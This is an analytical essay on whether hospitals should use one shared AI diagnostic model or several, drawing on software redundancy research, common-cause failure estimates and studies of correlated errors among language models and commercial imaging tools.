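Perhaps the most compelling objection to a monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it may stop learning too early. Suppose two drugs treat the same condition and hospitals always prescribe the one with the better results so far. If the more effective drug does poorly at first by chance, hospitals may abandon it and never collect the results that would correct the mistake.

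Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, this failure is more likely when everyone shares one set of results than when several groups learn separately. If a single group has a 20% chance of settling permanently on the worse drug, the chance that five separate groups all do so is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If even one group settles on the better drug while others use the worse one, anyone who pools their records will eventually see which is better.

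The theorem assumes that each decision-maker can choose any option whatever the others do. Two hospitals can usually prescribe the same drug, but two firms can't employ the same person, so the theorem fits treatment decisions better than the hiring decisions that Hedden and Raghavan mostly discuss. They say the theorem is a strong reason to favour polyculture where its assumptions hold.

Still, the theorem measures what society could learn, and patients benefit only when someone acts on that knowledge. Until someone compares the groups, the expected share of patients on the worse drug is 20% under either arrangement. A monoculture can also gather the missing information in other ways. Hedden and Raghavan note that it may be enough if a small fraction of people don't follow the algorithm's advice, and medicine has randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance to learn which works better.

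### Consistency and validation

The medical argument for standardisation is older than AI. Health researchers use the term "unwarranted variation" for differences in care that patients' conditions and wishes do not explain. If one emergency doctor admits most people with a certain kind of chest pain and another sends most of them home, a patient's care depends on who is on shift. Hedden and Raghavan think algorithms can certainly achieve greater consistency, while many people doubt that algorithms will reduce bias.

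Creel considers the same variation fortunate. It does offer a second chance to a patient who sees two doctors, but if a patient sees only one, the result depends on which doctor they happen to get.

A single model also needs only one validation. A health system with ten models could test all of them on the same past records, so it would not run short of patients. But for each model its staff would have to set an alert threshold, check the results for groups such as dialysis patients, teach clinicians what the score means, and repeat much of this after every update. With a fixed budget, each model would get about a tenth of the attention. Nurses who move between hospitals would also have to remember that a score of 60 is alarming at one and routine at another. (Supporters add that a single model is easier to repair.)

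Even thorough validation can miss a correlated error if the records used for testing contain the same mistake. For example, if past records label some heart attacks as indigestion, a model that repeats the mistake will pass the test.

### What it costs to use a less accurate reader

When sites use different models, some patients get a less accurate model than others, unless all the models are equally accurate. The size of this disadvantage depends on how much the models differ in accuracy, and the differences between diagnostic readers can be very large.

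Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The system questions a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as it learns more. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians were right in 36% of cases when they used textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they didn't. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

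With a gap that wide, accuracy can matter more than independence. If two physicians were each right in 36% of the hard cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 41% of those cases. The AI alone was wrong in 17%. Four such physicians would all be wrong equally often, but someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the four.

The study tested physicians working alone, though, and not the specialists or teams to whom hospitals normally send such cases. The cases were also simulated, so the scores don't show how real patients would fare.

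More importantly for the choice between one model and several, the study compares an AI with physicians, not with another AI a hospital might buy. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), gives some idea of the gaps between AI systems. OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% by itself, and MAI-DxO scored 79.9% or 85.5%, depending on how much it could spend on tests. Across models from several companies, adding the MAI-DxO method raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. In the 2026 study, much of the improvement came from stronger base models, and the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Sizov (2026) in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news report.

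Suppose a health system sees 1,000 hard cases a year and can buy a model that is right 83% of the time or one that is right 72% of the time. If every hospital uses the better model, 170 patients get a wrong diagnosis. If each model handles half the cases, 225 do. Using different models at different sites would therefore lead to 55 more wrong diagnoses a year, which is a lot of harm to accept in exchange for less clustered errors.

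The weaker model could still be useful as a second reader. If the two models erred independently, both would be wrong in only 4.8% of cases (0.17 × 0.28). So the accuracy gap is a good argument against giving some hospitals only the weaker model, but not against running both models on every patient. MAI-DxO's panel doesn't show whether a second reader is worth having, because its agents all run on one base model and may make the same mistakes.

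### Why the reply is weaker for diagnosis

Hedden and Raghavan's reply to the exclusion argument depends on the number of places being fixed, and they concede that it does not cover firms that accept everyone above a set score. Most diagnosis uses a threshold of this kind. A troponin test, which detects damage to heart muscle, is positive above a certain level however many other patients test positive.

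Hedden and Raghavan discuss a similar case, film awards. Awards shows can all choose the same best actor, so if they all used one ranking, more actors would go without a prize. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to reduce this effect, because nobody would watch the later shows if the winners were always the same. Hospitals have no comparable reason to diagnose heart attacks differently from one another.

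A defender of the single model can reply that thresholds can change. Scanners and specialists are limited, so a health system that adds a second model may have to raise both models' thresholds to keep false alarms manageable. A fair comparison would then be between arrangements with the same false-alarm rate.

The table below makes that comparison for a model that misses 10% of sick patients and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy ones. The calculation assumes that sick patients score higher than healthy ones by a fixed amount, with normally distributed noise that is independent between models. The last column shows the results if one of the two models scores patients with some form of the disease as if they were healthy.

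| Arrangement, with 5% false alarms | Missed when both models can recognise the disease | Missed when one of the two is blind to it |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% or 95%, depending on the model |
| Two models, either of which can raise the alarm | 2.7% | 16% |
| Two models, with their scores averaged | 0.6% | 34% |

Even with the higher thresholds, two models do much better than one in the middle column, so limited capacity doesn't justify the ordinary shared model, though it does strengthen the case for a shared ensemble. Averaging misses the fewest patients when the errors are random, as Hedden and Raghavan's simulation would suggest. They note that averaging is the best way to combine estimates with normally distributed noise, and that taking the highest score can be useless when a few scores are wildly wrong.

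But when one model can't detect a problem that the other can, averaging their scores misses twice as many patients as alerting when either score is high, because the low score offsets much of the high one. A health system that builds an ensemble has to choose the rule before it knows which kind of error it will face. If it shows clinicians only the average, it also hides disagreement between the models that could prompt a doctor to look again.

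## The safety engineers' case: diversity helps, but less than expected

Critics of shared models assume that the different models in a polyculture would fail on different people, and defenders assume the same of the models in their ensembles. Safety engineers have studied this assumption in pumps, flight controls and software since the 1970s. They have found that adding a second channel (a backup component or program) of a different design usually makes a system safer, but by much less than it would if the two channels failed independently. They therefore want to know how often both channels fail together before anyone relies on the pair.

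### Redundant parts and the beta factor

Engineers build in redundancy by installing more parts than a job needs, such as a second cooling pump in case the first fails. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that common-cause failures undermine this redundancy, because a single event can disable both pumps. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance among the typical causes.

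The simplest measure of the problem is the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failure rate that has a common cause. The method treats all other failures as independent. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, it also assumes that the common cause disables every component in the group whenever it occurs.

Suppose two channels each fail on 1% of demands and β is 0.1. The common cause disables both on 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of demands. Each channel also fails independently on 0.9% of demands, and these failures coincide on 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081%. In total, both channels fail on about 0.108% of demands. That is about nine times less often than one channel alone, but about eleven times more often than the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent.

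Adding channels beyond the second helps little. A third lowers the rate from 0.108% to just over 0.1%, and no number of channels can bring it below 0.1%, because the common cause disables them all. Getting below 0.1% requires making the common cause rarer. If the channels are copies of one program, β is 1 for any mistake in the program, so a second copy adds no protection against it.

For nuclear plants, analysts estimate such figures from records of real failures. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method most US plants use, which estimates what share of failures disable exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. For a pair of motor-driven pumps, an estimated 1.07% of failures disable both. (Such a failure counts once here but appears in both pumps' records, so the equivalent β is about 2%.) For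 failures with an environmental cause, such as debris or heat, the estimate is 3.5%.

These estimates are getting harder to make because the failures are getting rarer. The US database has 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 and 13 for 2017–2020. For digital control systems, Ma and colleagues report that Idaho National Laboratory is still exploring whether operating records can supply estimates at all. So the β of 0.1 above is only an illustration, and a value measured on pumps is not evidence about two AI models.

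### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and every copy contains the same mistakes. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run together, and the system takes the majority's answer. They hoped that people who worked apart would make different mistakes. Engineers soon used simpler two-program systems, for example in the Airbus A310's wing flaps and in railway signals around Gothenburg.

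The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted reference program.

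Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the programs' individual failure rates that 127 shared failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

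Similar training at one university doesn't explain it either, because the faults that programs shared turned up at both universities. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student who had to test whether three points lie on a straight line checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

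Even so, voting helped a great deal. According to Knight and Leveson's later figures, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 0.004%, a roughly 18-fold improvement. If the programs had failed at the same individual rates but without correlation, the groups would have failed on about 0.0001%, an improvement of more than 600-fold. The groups also varied a lot. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

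### The dispute, and where to spend the effort

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. They said it had used a casual process, inadequate tests and a small problem, and that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to a UCLA experiment in which teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

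In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test. Different faults in unrelated parts of two programs had made both programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA group had not published how often its programs failed together. Knight and Leveson also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification dictated so many of the algorithms that the programs had nearly the same design. Their own programs failed less often than those in any earlier UCLA experiment that had reported a failure rate.

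The reply is convincing on the main point. A later NASA-led experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. By Knight and Leveson's account, it also found that the programs did not fail independently, and one of their critics was on the team. The usual size of the correlation remained less clear. Another former critic, Michael Lyu, and his colleagues Cai and Vouk still called fault correlation a debatable topic in their 2005 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

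Leveson and Knight wrote that diversity would not be their first choice for making software safer, though they did not conclude that it was useless. They added that hardly anyone had checked whether spending the same money on sophisticated testing or formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) would achieve more. Their 1986 paper recommends the approach of hardware designers, who look for the specific ways in which channels could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than counting on different designs to fail differently.

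Boeing made a similar judgement about its 777 airliner. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it decided against diverse software because keeping the development teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Airbus, however, chose diverse software for its A320.

Testing isn't an easy substitute, though. In a comparison by Leveson and Timothy Shimeall, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Leveson and Knight thought this made sense because test writers probably find the same things hard as programmers do.

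### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, which write and test programs by themselves. Using five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, they produced 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of the 48 made no errors on a million inputs.

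The other 21 programs often failed together. Two or more failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs came from different agent systems. Most of the shared failures occurred because the specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the points form a long, flat triangle.

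Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for the method, but much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average single program would have failed about 173 times. Voting did little about the shared mistake. About a third of the groups of three still failed, on an average of 416 inputs each, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. In effect, voting removed the failures caused by the shared mistake unless two members of a group had made it, in which case almost all of those failures remained.

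### Why independent builders still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained that independently written programs can fail together because some cases are harder than others.

They imagine all the programs that people might write to a given specification. The difficulty of a case x, written θ(x), is the fraction of those programs that would fail on it. A program picked at random therefore fails on x with probability θ(x), and its overall failure rate is the average of θ over all cases, written E θ.

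Now pick two programs independently. On any particular case, knowing that one failed tells you nothing about the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall rate of joint failure is the average of that square, E(θ²). Since the variance of θ is by definition E(θ²) − (E θ)²,

P(both fail) = (E θ)² + Var θ

The first term is the independence baseline. The second term can't be negative, so two programs picked this way can't do better than the baseline on average, and they match it only if every case is equally hard.

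The same holds for two diagnostic models. Suppose 90% of patients are easy cases, which each model gets wrong 0.5% of the time, and 10% are hard cases, which each model gets wrong 20% of the time.

| Cases | Share of patients | One model is wrong | Both models are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 4% |
| All | 100% | 2.45% | 0.40% |

If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong for 2.45% × 2.45% = 0.06% of patients. The actual rate is nearly seven times that. When the first model gets a patient wrong, there is an 82% chance that the patient is a hard case, which raises the chance that the second model is also wrong from 2.45% to 16%. Adding the second model still cuts the misses to about a sixth.

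The gap widens with more models. Three would all be wrong for 0.08% of patients, about 54 times the 0.0015% expected if their errors were independent. In an example with much rarer failures, Eckhardt and Lee found that a voting system would need 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, rather than the five it would need if programs failed independently.

Majority voting can even make things worse. If 60% of all possible models would miss some rare presentation, a single model picked at random misses it 60% of the time, a majority of three 65%, and a majority of five 68%. Extra models still help if staff act on any one alarm, since three models would all miss it only 22% of the time. Like the blind model in the last section's table, this is a reason to keep an alarm visible even when only one model raises it.

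### Building models to be different

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same pool, so the same cases are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate becomes

P(both fail) = E θ_A × E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

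The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. So the joint rate can, in theory, be lower than it would be if failures were independent.

The next table shows how much this could help, depending on the overlap between the two models' hard patients. Each model has the same error rates as before and its own hard 10% of patients.

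| Share of one model's hard cases that are also hard for the other | Both models are wrong |
|---|---|
| All | 0.40% |
| Half | 0.21% |
| One in ten (the overlap expected by chance) | 0.06% |
| None | 0.02% |

Each model is wrong for 2.45% of patients in every row, so a buyer couldn't tell which row applies by testing them separately, and brochures that describe different architectures wouldn't help. Littlewood and colleagues think that different methods will nearly always have somewhat different hard cases, which makes the top row too pessimistic. But they see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They conclude from both probability models that engineers have to measure dependence and can't assume it is absent.

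They also warn against accepting a poor second channel just because it is different. In the example, suppose the second model could be either the same kind as the first or one whose errors are completely unrelated to the first's. The unrelated model is the better partner only if it is wrong for less than about 16% of patients. If it is wrong for 25%, both models would be wrong for 0.61% of patients, compared with 0.40% for two models of the same kind.

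Testing can reduce diversity too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs more alike in how they fail. If a health system tested two models on the same records and had both vendors fix the errors it found, the remaining errors would tend to be ones that don't show up on those records, and both models could have them.

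### What carries over to clinical AI

The idea that some cases are harder than others applies well to medical AI. A faint fracture or a heart attack without chest pain could be hard for any model, whoever built it, although clinical data is needed to show how much difficulty varies between real patients. The rule about measuring how often models fail together, instead of comparing their designs, also applies.

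Using different models does not remove the danger of a shared input. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, study groups of AI agents that vote on whether to allow an action. They count the fewest separate faults that could reach enough voters to approve it. If three of five votes are enough and three of the agents read the same out-of-date data feed, that number is one, even if every agent runs on a different model. He and Yu prove that adding voters without raising the number of votes required can never increase this number. For a hospital with one faulty laboratory interface, a second source of evidence, such as a repeat blood test, could therefore be more useful than a second model.

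The assumption that the builders work independently fits clinical models poorly. Knight and Leveson's two groups of students were 3,000 miles apart, but two clinical models may share a base model, training records or labels. They can then fail together even on cases that are not generally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee's formula will underestimate how often they do. On the other hand, writing a second program roughly doubled a software project's development costs, whereas a hospital can often buy a second model ready-made.

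Shared errors are in one way easier to measure in diagnostic models than in flight software, because diagnostic models fail far more often. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates aircraft need. But in 5,000 patients with known diagnoses, the two models in the first example would both be wrong about 20 times, compared with three times under independence. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) apply the same reasoning to a clinician and a language model. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, both are wrong 1.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%), compared with 0.71% under independence. In that example, 1,000 cases would be enough to reject independence but not to show how large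 the excess is.

But a hospital has no reference program to supply the right answers. It has to establish each patient's true diagnosis, even when the models agree. Knight and Leveson criticised earlier experiments for assuming that an answer was correct whenever two programs agreed on it, because that hides the errors the programs share. One hospital's result also may not apply at another. At a referral hospital where 30% of patients are hard cases instead of 10%, the same two models would both be wrong for 1.2% of patients, three times as many.

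Many engineered systems can also fall back on a safe state when their channels disagree. The Gothenburg signals turned red, and the A310's flap system disconnected and left the crew to use backup procedures. In a plant with two protection channels, either one can trigger a shutdown. Medicine seldom has such a default, since treating everyone whom either model flags would harm some healthy people, and treating nobody would harm the sick. Staff therefore have to spend time resolving the disagreement.

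All of these calculations also assume that more than one model reviews each case. If sites used different models but each case went through only one, each patient's chance of a wrong answer would stay at 2.45%.

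## Do different models fail on different patients?

A hospital that buys a second model hopes it will catch what the first one misses, but both models may fail on the same patients, and they may also give the same wrong answer. Suppose a patient has a blood clot in the lung. If one model suggests pneumonia and the other heart failure, both are wrong, but the disagreement may prompt a doctor to look again. If both suggest pneumonia, the doctor gets no such warning. For a yes-or-no finding such as a fracture, there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

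The largest studies used exam questions rather than patients, and researchers disagree about how to interpret them.

### Language models often choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models tested on the same questions. The leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each.

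The study counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Including correct answers would hide the effect, because two good models agree on most questions by both being right. On HELM, models that picked at random among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, the chance rate was 12.7% and the average was 42.3%. Every pair on Hugging Face exceeded the chance rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

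Models from the same company matched more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also matched more often, even across companies. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. This is a problem for hospitals, because a careful buyer would probably choose the two most accurate models from different sellers.

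*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓), so they would agree on 65.3%. Only agreement beyond that level counts as similarity. According to Kim and colleagues, the measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

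These results show that models give the same wrong answers, but not how often two models are wrong on the same question. They also depend on how people wrote the tests. Exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, so two otherwise unrelated models can choose the same one. If the official answer is mistaken, the best models may all give the correct answer and be marked wrong, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

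### How much of the agreement is due to difficulty

Nikhil Garg, one of Kim's co-authors, later re-examined the same leaderboards with Nathanael Jo and Manish Raghavan in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They start from Eckhardt and Lee's point that errors will appear correlated almost anywhere if the independence baseline ignores differences in difficulty.

Their first experiment added difficulty to the baseline, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The probability that model j is right on item i is

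P(right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the normal curve that turns the total into a probability. Each answer option was a separate item, which a model got right by choosing the correct option or by not choosing a wrong one. So a wrong option that most models chose counted as a hard item.

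Jo and colleagues then compared each model's results with the formula's predictions and checked whether the differences were correlated between models. When the formula included only ability, the differences were strongly correlated, as earlier studies had found. When it also included difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models the correlation became slightly negative.

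The second experiment shows why it may be too optimistic to conclude from this result alone that the models are close to independent once the baseline allows for hard questions. The researchers trained 57 models to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and were likely to make similar mistakes because they all work the same way. But when the researchers estimated difficulty from the forests alone, the forests looked independent. Their correlation appeared only as the researchers added other kinds of models. OpenAI's models on HELM likewise looked unrelated until the researchers added models from other companies.

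The method has to infer how hard each case is from the models' own mistakes. If every forest has the same flaw, the people it affects look like hard cases, and the baseline treats the flaw as difficulty. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of joint errors look independent. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when the available models are alike.

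The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right for HELM, where the models may be too similar for the method to work. The Hugging Face models were more varied. They fell into two groups that corresponded more closely to who built them than to which subjects they were good at, so the researchers concluded that some of the monoculture there was real. Together, the two papers seem to show that shared origins make models' errors more alike, but by less than the raw figures of 42% and 60% suggest.

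### Why the cause matters

Suppose the earlier pair of models, which each miss 10% of patients and jointly miss 4%, read the scans of 1,000 patients who have a disease.

| Result | Patients expected if errors are independent | Patients observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both models find the disease | 810 | 840 |
| Only one model finds it | 180 | 120 |
| Neither model finds it | 10 | 40 |

The second model finds 60 of the 100 patients the first one missed. It would find 90 if the two models' errors were independent, but 60 is still a large improvement. That count doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, so a hospital could weigh it directly against the cost and the extra false alarms.

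The table doesn't show why both models missed the same 40 patients, and the best remedy depends on the reason. If the disease leaves no visible trace on their scans, another model won't find it either, and the hospital would do better to pay for a blood test or a different kind of scan. But if both models learned from labels that left out one form of the disease, a model trained on better labels might find 36 of the 40, assuming it misses the usual 10%.

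Some findings are undetectable by any model. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial tools on 1,707 chest X-rays from patients who had also had a CT scan, which shows much more detail. The CT scans confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists who knew where to look could see only 1,981 of them (55%) on the X-rays. A second X-ray model, whoever made it, is unlikely to help with the other 1,592.

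### Skin lesions and genetic variants

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a failure matrix to record joint errors. The matrix has a row for each person and a column for each decision-maker, with a 1 wherever that decision-maker failed that person. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure. The average of a column is that decision-maker's error rate.

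They first applied it to commercial systems for recognising speech, judging the tone of a text and reading emotions in faces. On one set of face photographs, three companies' systems failed on 28%, 34% and 39% of the images. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on the same image 3.8% of the time, but this happened 15.2% of the time. Updates didn't help much with these shared failures. Cases that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes a system could have corrected, but only about 10% of the ones it did correct. So a patient whom every model fails may not benefit much when sellers improve their products one at a time.

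They then examined how two models and two board-certified dermatologists had classified 656 photographs of biopsied skin lesions as malignant or benign. On the darkest skin, both models were wrong on the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often than the independence baseline. On the lightest skin, this happened 1.5 points less often than the baseline. The dermatologists' results were more alike than the models' for every skin tone, and their similarity did not differ significantly between tones. In this small comparison, a second dermatologist was a less independent check than a second model. The models date from 2017 and 2020, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

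The dermatologists' answers also give a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models. The models' joint failures almost exactly matched the independence baseline on lesions that both dermatologists classified correctly, but exceeded it on lesions that both got wrong. This supports the view that difficulty explains much of the overlap, though it may not explain all of it. Toups and colleagues estimated that for difficulty alone to account for the commercial systems' results, about a quarter of cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which they considered extreme.

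In clinical genetics, models tend to fail on the same cases but give different wrong answers. Geneticists decide whether a DNA variant causes disease partly by reading published studies and giving each a standard code for the type and strength of its evidence. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) tested eight language models on this task with 205 cases. In 74.6% of cases, none of the models chose a correct code. Models tended to be right or wrong on the same cases, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.96. But most pairs chose the same code in only 40% to 60% of cases, so when they were wrong they often disagreed. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were much more alike. Comparing two models' answers would often have shown the geneticist that something was wrong, but the second model would rarely have supplied the right code.

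### Newer language models on clinical cases

The most recent evidence that clinical models fail together comes from a small set of very hard cases. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven public AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic and mostly with X-rays. The best system passed 8 cases, and all seven failed the same 11. If their errors were independent, their individual failure rates would predict about 6 such shared failures. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture, and no system expressed doubt about any case it failed.

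On average, two systems both passed or both failed a case 74.4% of the time, compared with the 66.8% expected if their results were independent. Differences in difficulty between cases could easily produce that gap, especially as the doctors had picked cases they expected the models to fail. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems picked the same wrong option. This seems to be stronger evidence of a common flaw, although it is less surprising given that several of those options were answers systems had already given without being shown any options. Six of the scenarios appear twice, in different formats, so the small sample contains even fewer distinct cases. The team may also sell evaluations on the cases it has kept private.

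*LiveMedBench* (2026), by contrast, found little overlap between the cases on which different language models scored worst, and concluded that the models were failing on different cases. The researchers listed each model's 100 lowest-scoring cases and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

However, a low Jaccard score can still mean far more overlap than chance. In a test with 2,000 cases, two unrelated lists of 100 would share about 5 cases. If they shared 33, the Jaccard similarity would be only 0.2, but the overlap would be nearly seven times the chance level. A model's worst 100 cases can also differ from the cases it got wrong, since a weak model may fail on many more than 100 and a strong one on fewer. So this result shows that the models don't all struggle with one small set of badly written cases, but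 it doesn't show that they fail independently.

### Commercial imaging tools on the same scans

For a hospital choosing between products, the most relevant studies run several commercial tools on the same patients. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested three tools for detecting brain bleeds on 3,902 emergency scans that two radiologists had also read. There were 176 confirmed bleeds. The first radiologist missed 24 bleeds that at least one tool flagged. The second radiologist caught 16 of those and missed the other 8.

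This shows that the tools can add something to two human readers, but the study could not detect errors that all five readers shared. Reviewers settled the diagnosis only for the 385 scans that at least one radiologist or tool had marked as positive. The study counted the other 3,517 as negative because all five readers agreed, so any bleed they all missed would be among those scans. Knight and Leveson had the same objection to earlier software experiments.

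*Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* acknowledges a similar gap. Three commercial tools often detected different nodules (small growths) on the same scans. But no independent radiologist had read all the scans, so the number of nodules all three missed is unknown.

Products can also disagree because of their settings. In the chest X-ray comparison, one tool found more of the fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, while the other raised fewer false alarms about them. Two copies of one model with different alert thresholds would differ in the same way. The less sensitive copy would flag only patients the other had also flagged, so adding it would not catch any missed cases.

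AI tools may make errors that are more like each other's than like radiologists'. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* compared two tools with two radiologists on 353 nodules and masses in 102 patients. The radiologists had most trouble with faint, hazy nodules. The tools did worse when a patient had several nodules, when a nodule was near the centre of the lung, and when a mass was large or unusually shaped. The radiologists found 90% to 94% of the nodules and masses, while the tools found 80% to 89% and raised more false alarms.

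### When voting among models helps

If models make different mistakes, a majority vote should correct some of them. With three independent models that are each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time. But voting can be less accurate than the best model alone, even when errors are independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 70%, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the best one when it is right.

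Language models tested on Colombian law often missed the same questions and tended to choose the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If the models had kept their individual accuracies but erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

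Majority voting beat the average model, which was right on 74.6% of questions, by about ten points, and it beat 11 of the 15 models individually. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but that is true only in comparison with the best model. Voting is therefore useful to a buyer who doesn't know which model is best, which is common in medicine because small tests often can't show which product is better. On the 32 orthopaedic cases, for instance, the gap between the best and worst systems was small enough to be due to chance.

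They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. The figure is weak evidence for this, because if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The same caution applies to any claim that a group of clinical models "contains" the right diagnosis, unless someone can pick it out.

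A flaw in the test can look like a blind spot that all the models share. Of the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly, two referred to a government resolution that the models hadn't received, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Results on medical questions are similar. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions. Without reference material, the models answered 73.5% correctly on average. Four groups of three models, each deciding by majority vote, scored between 80% and 86.5%, but on average the groups did slightly worse than their best members.

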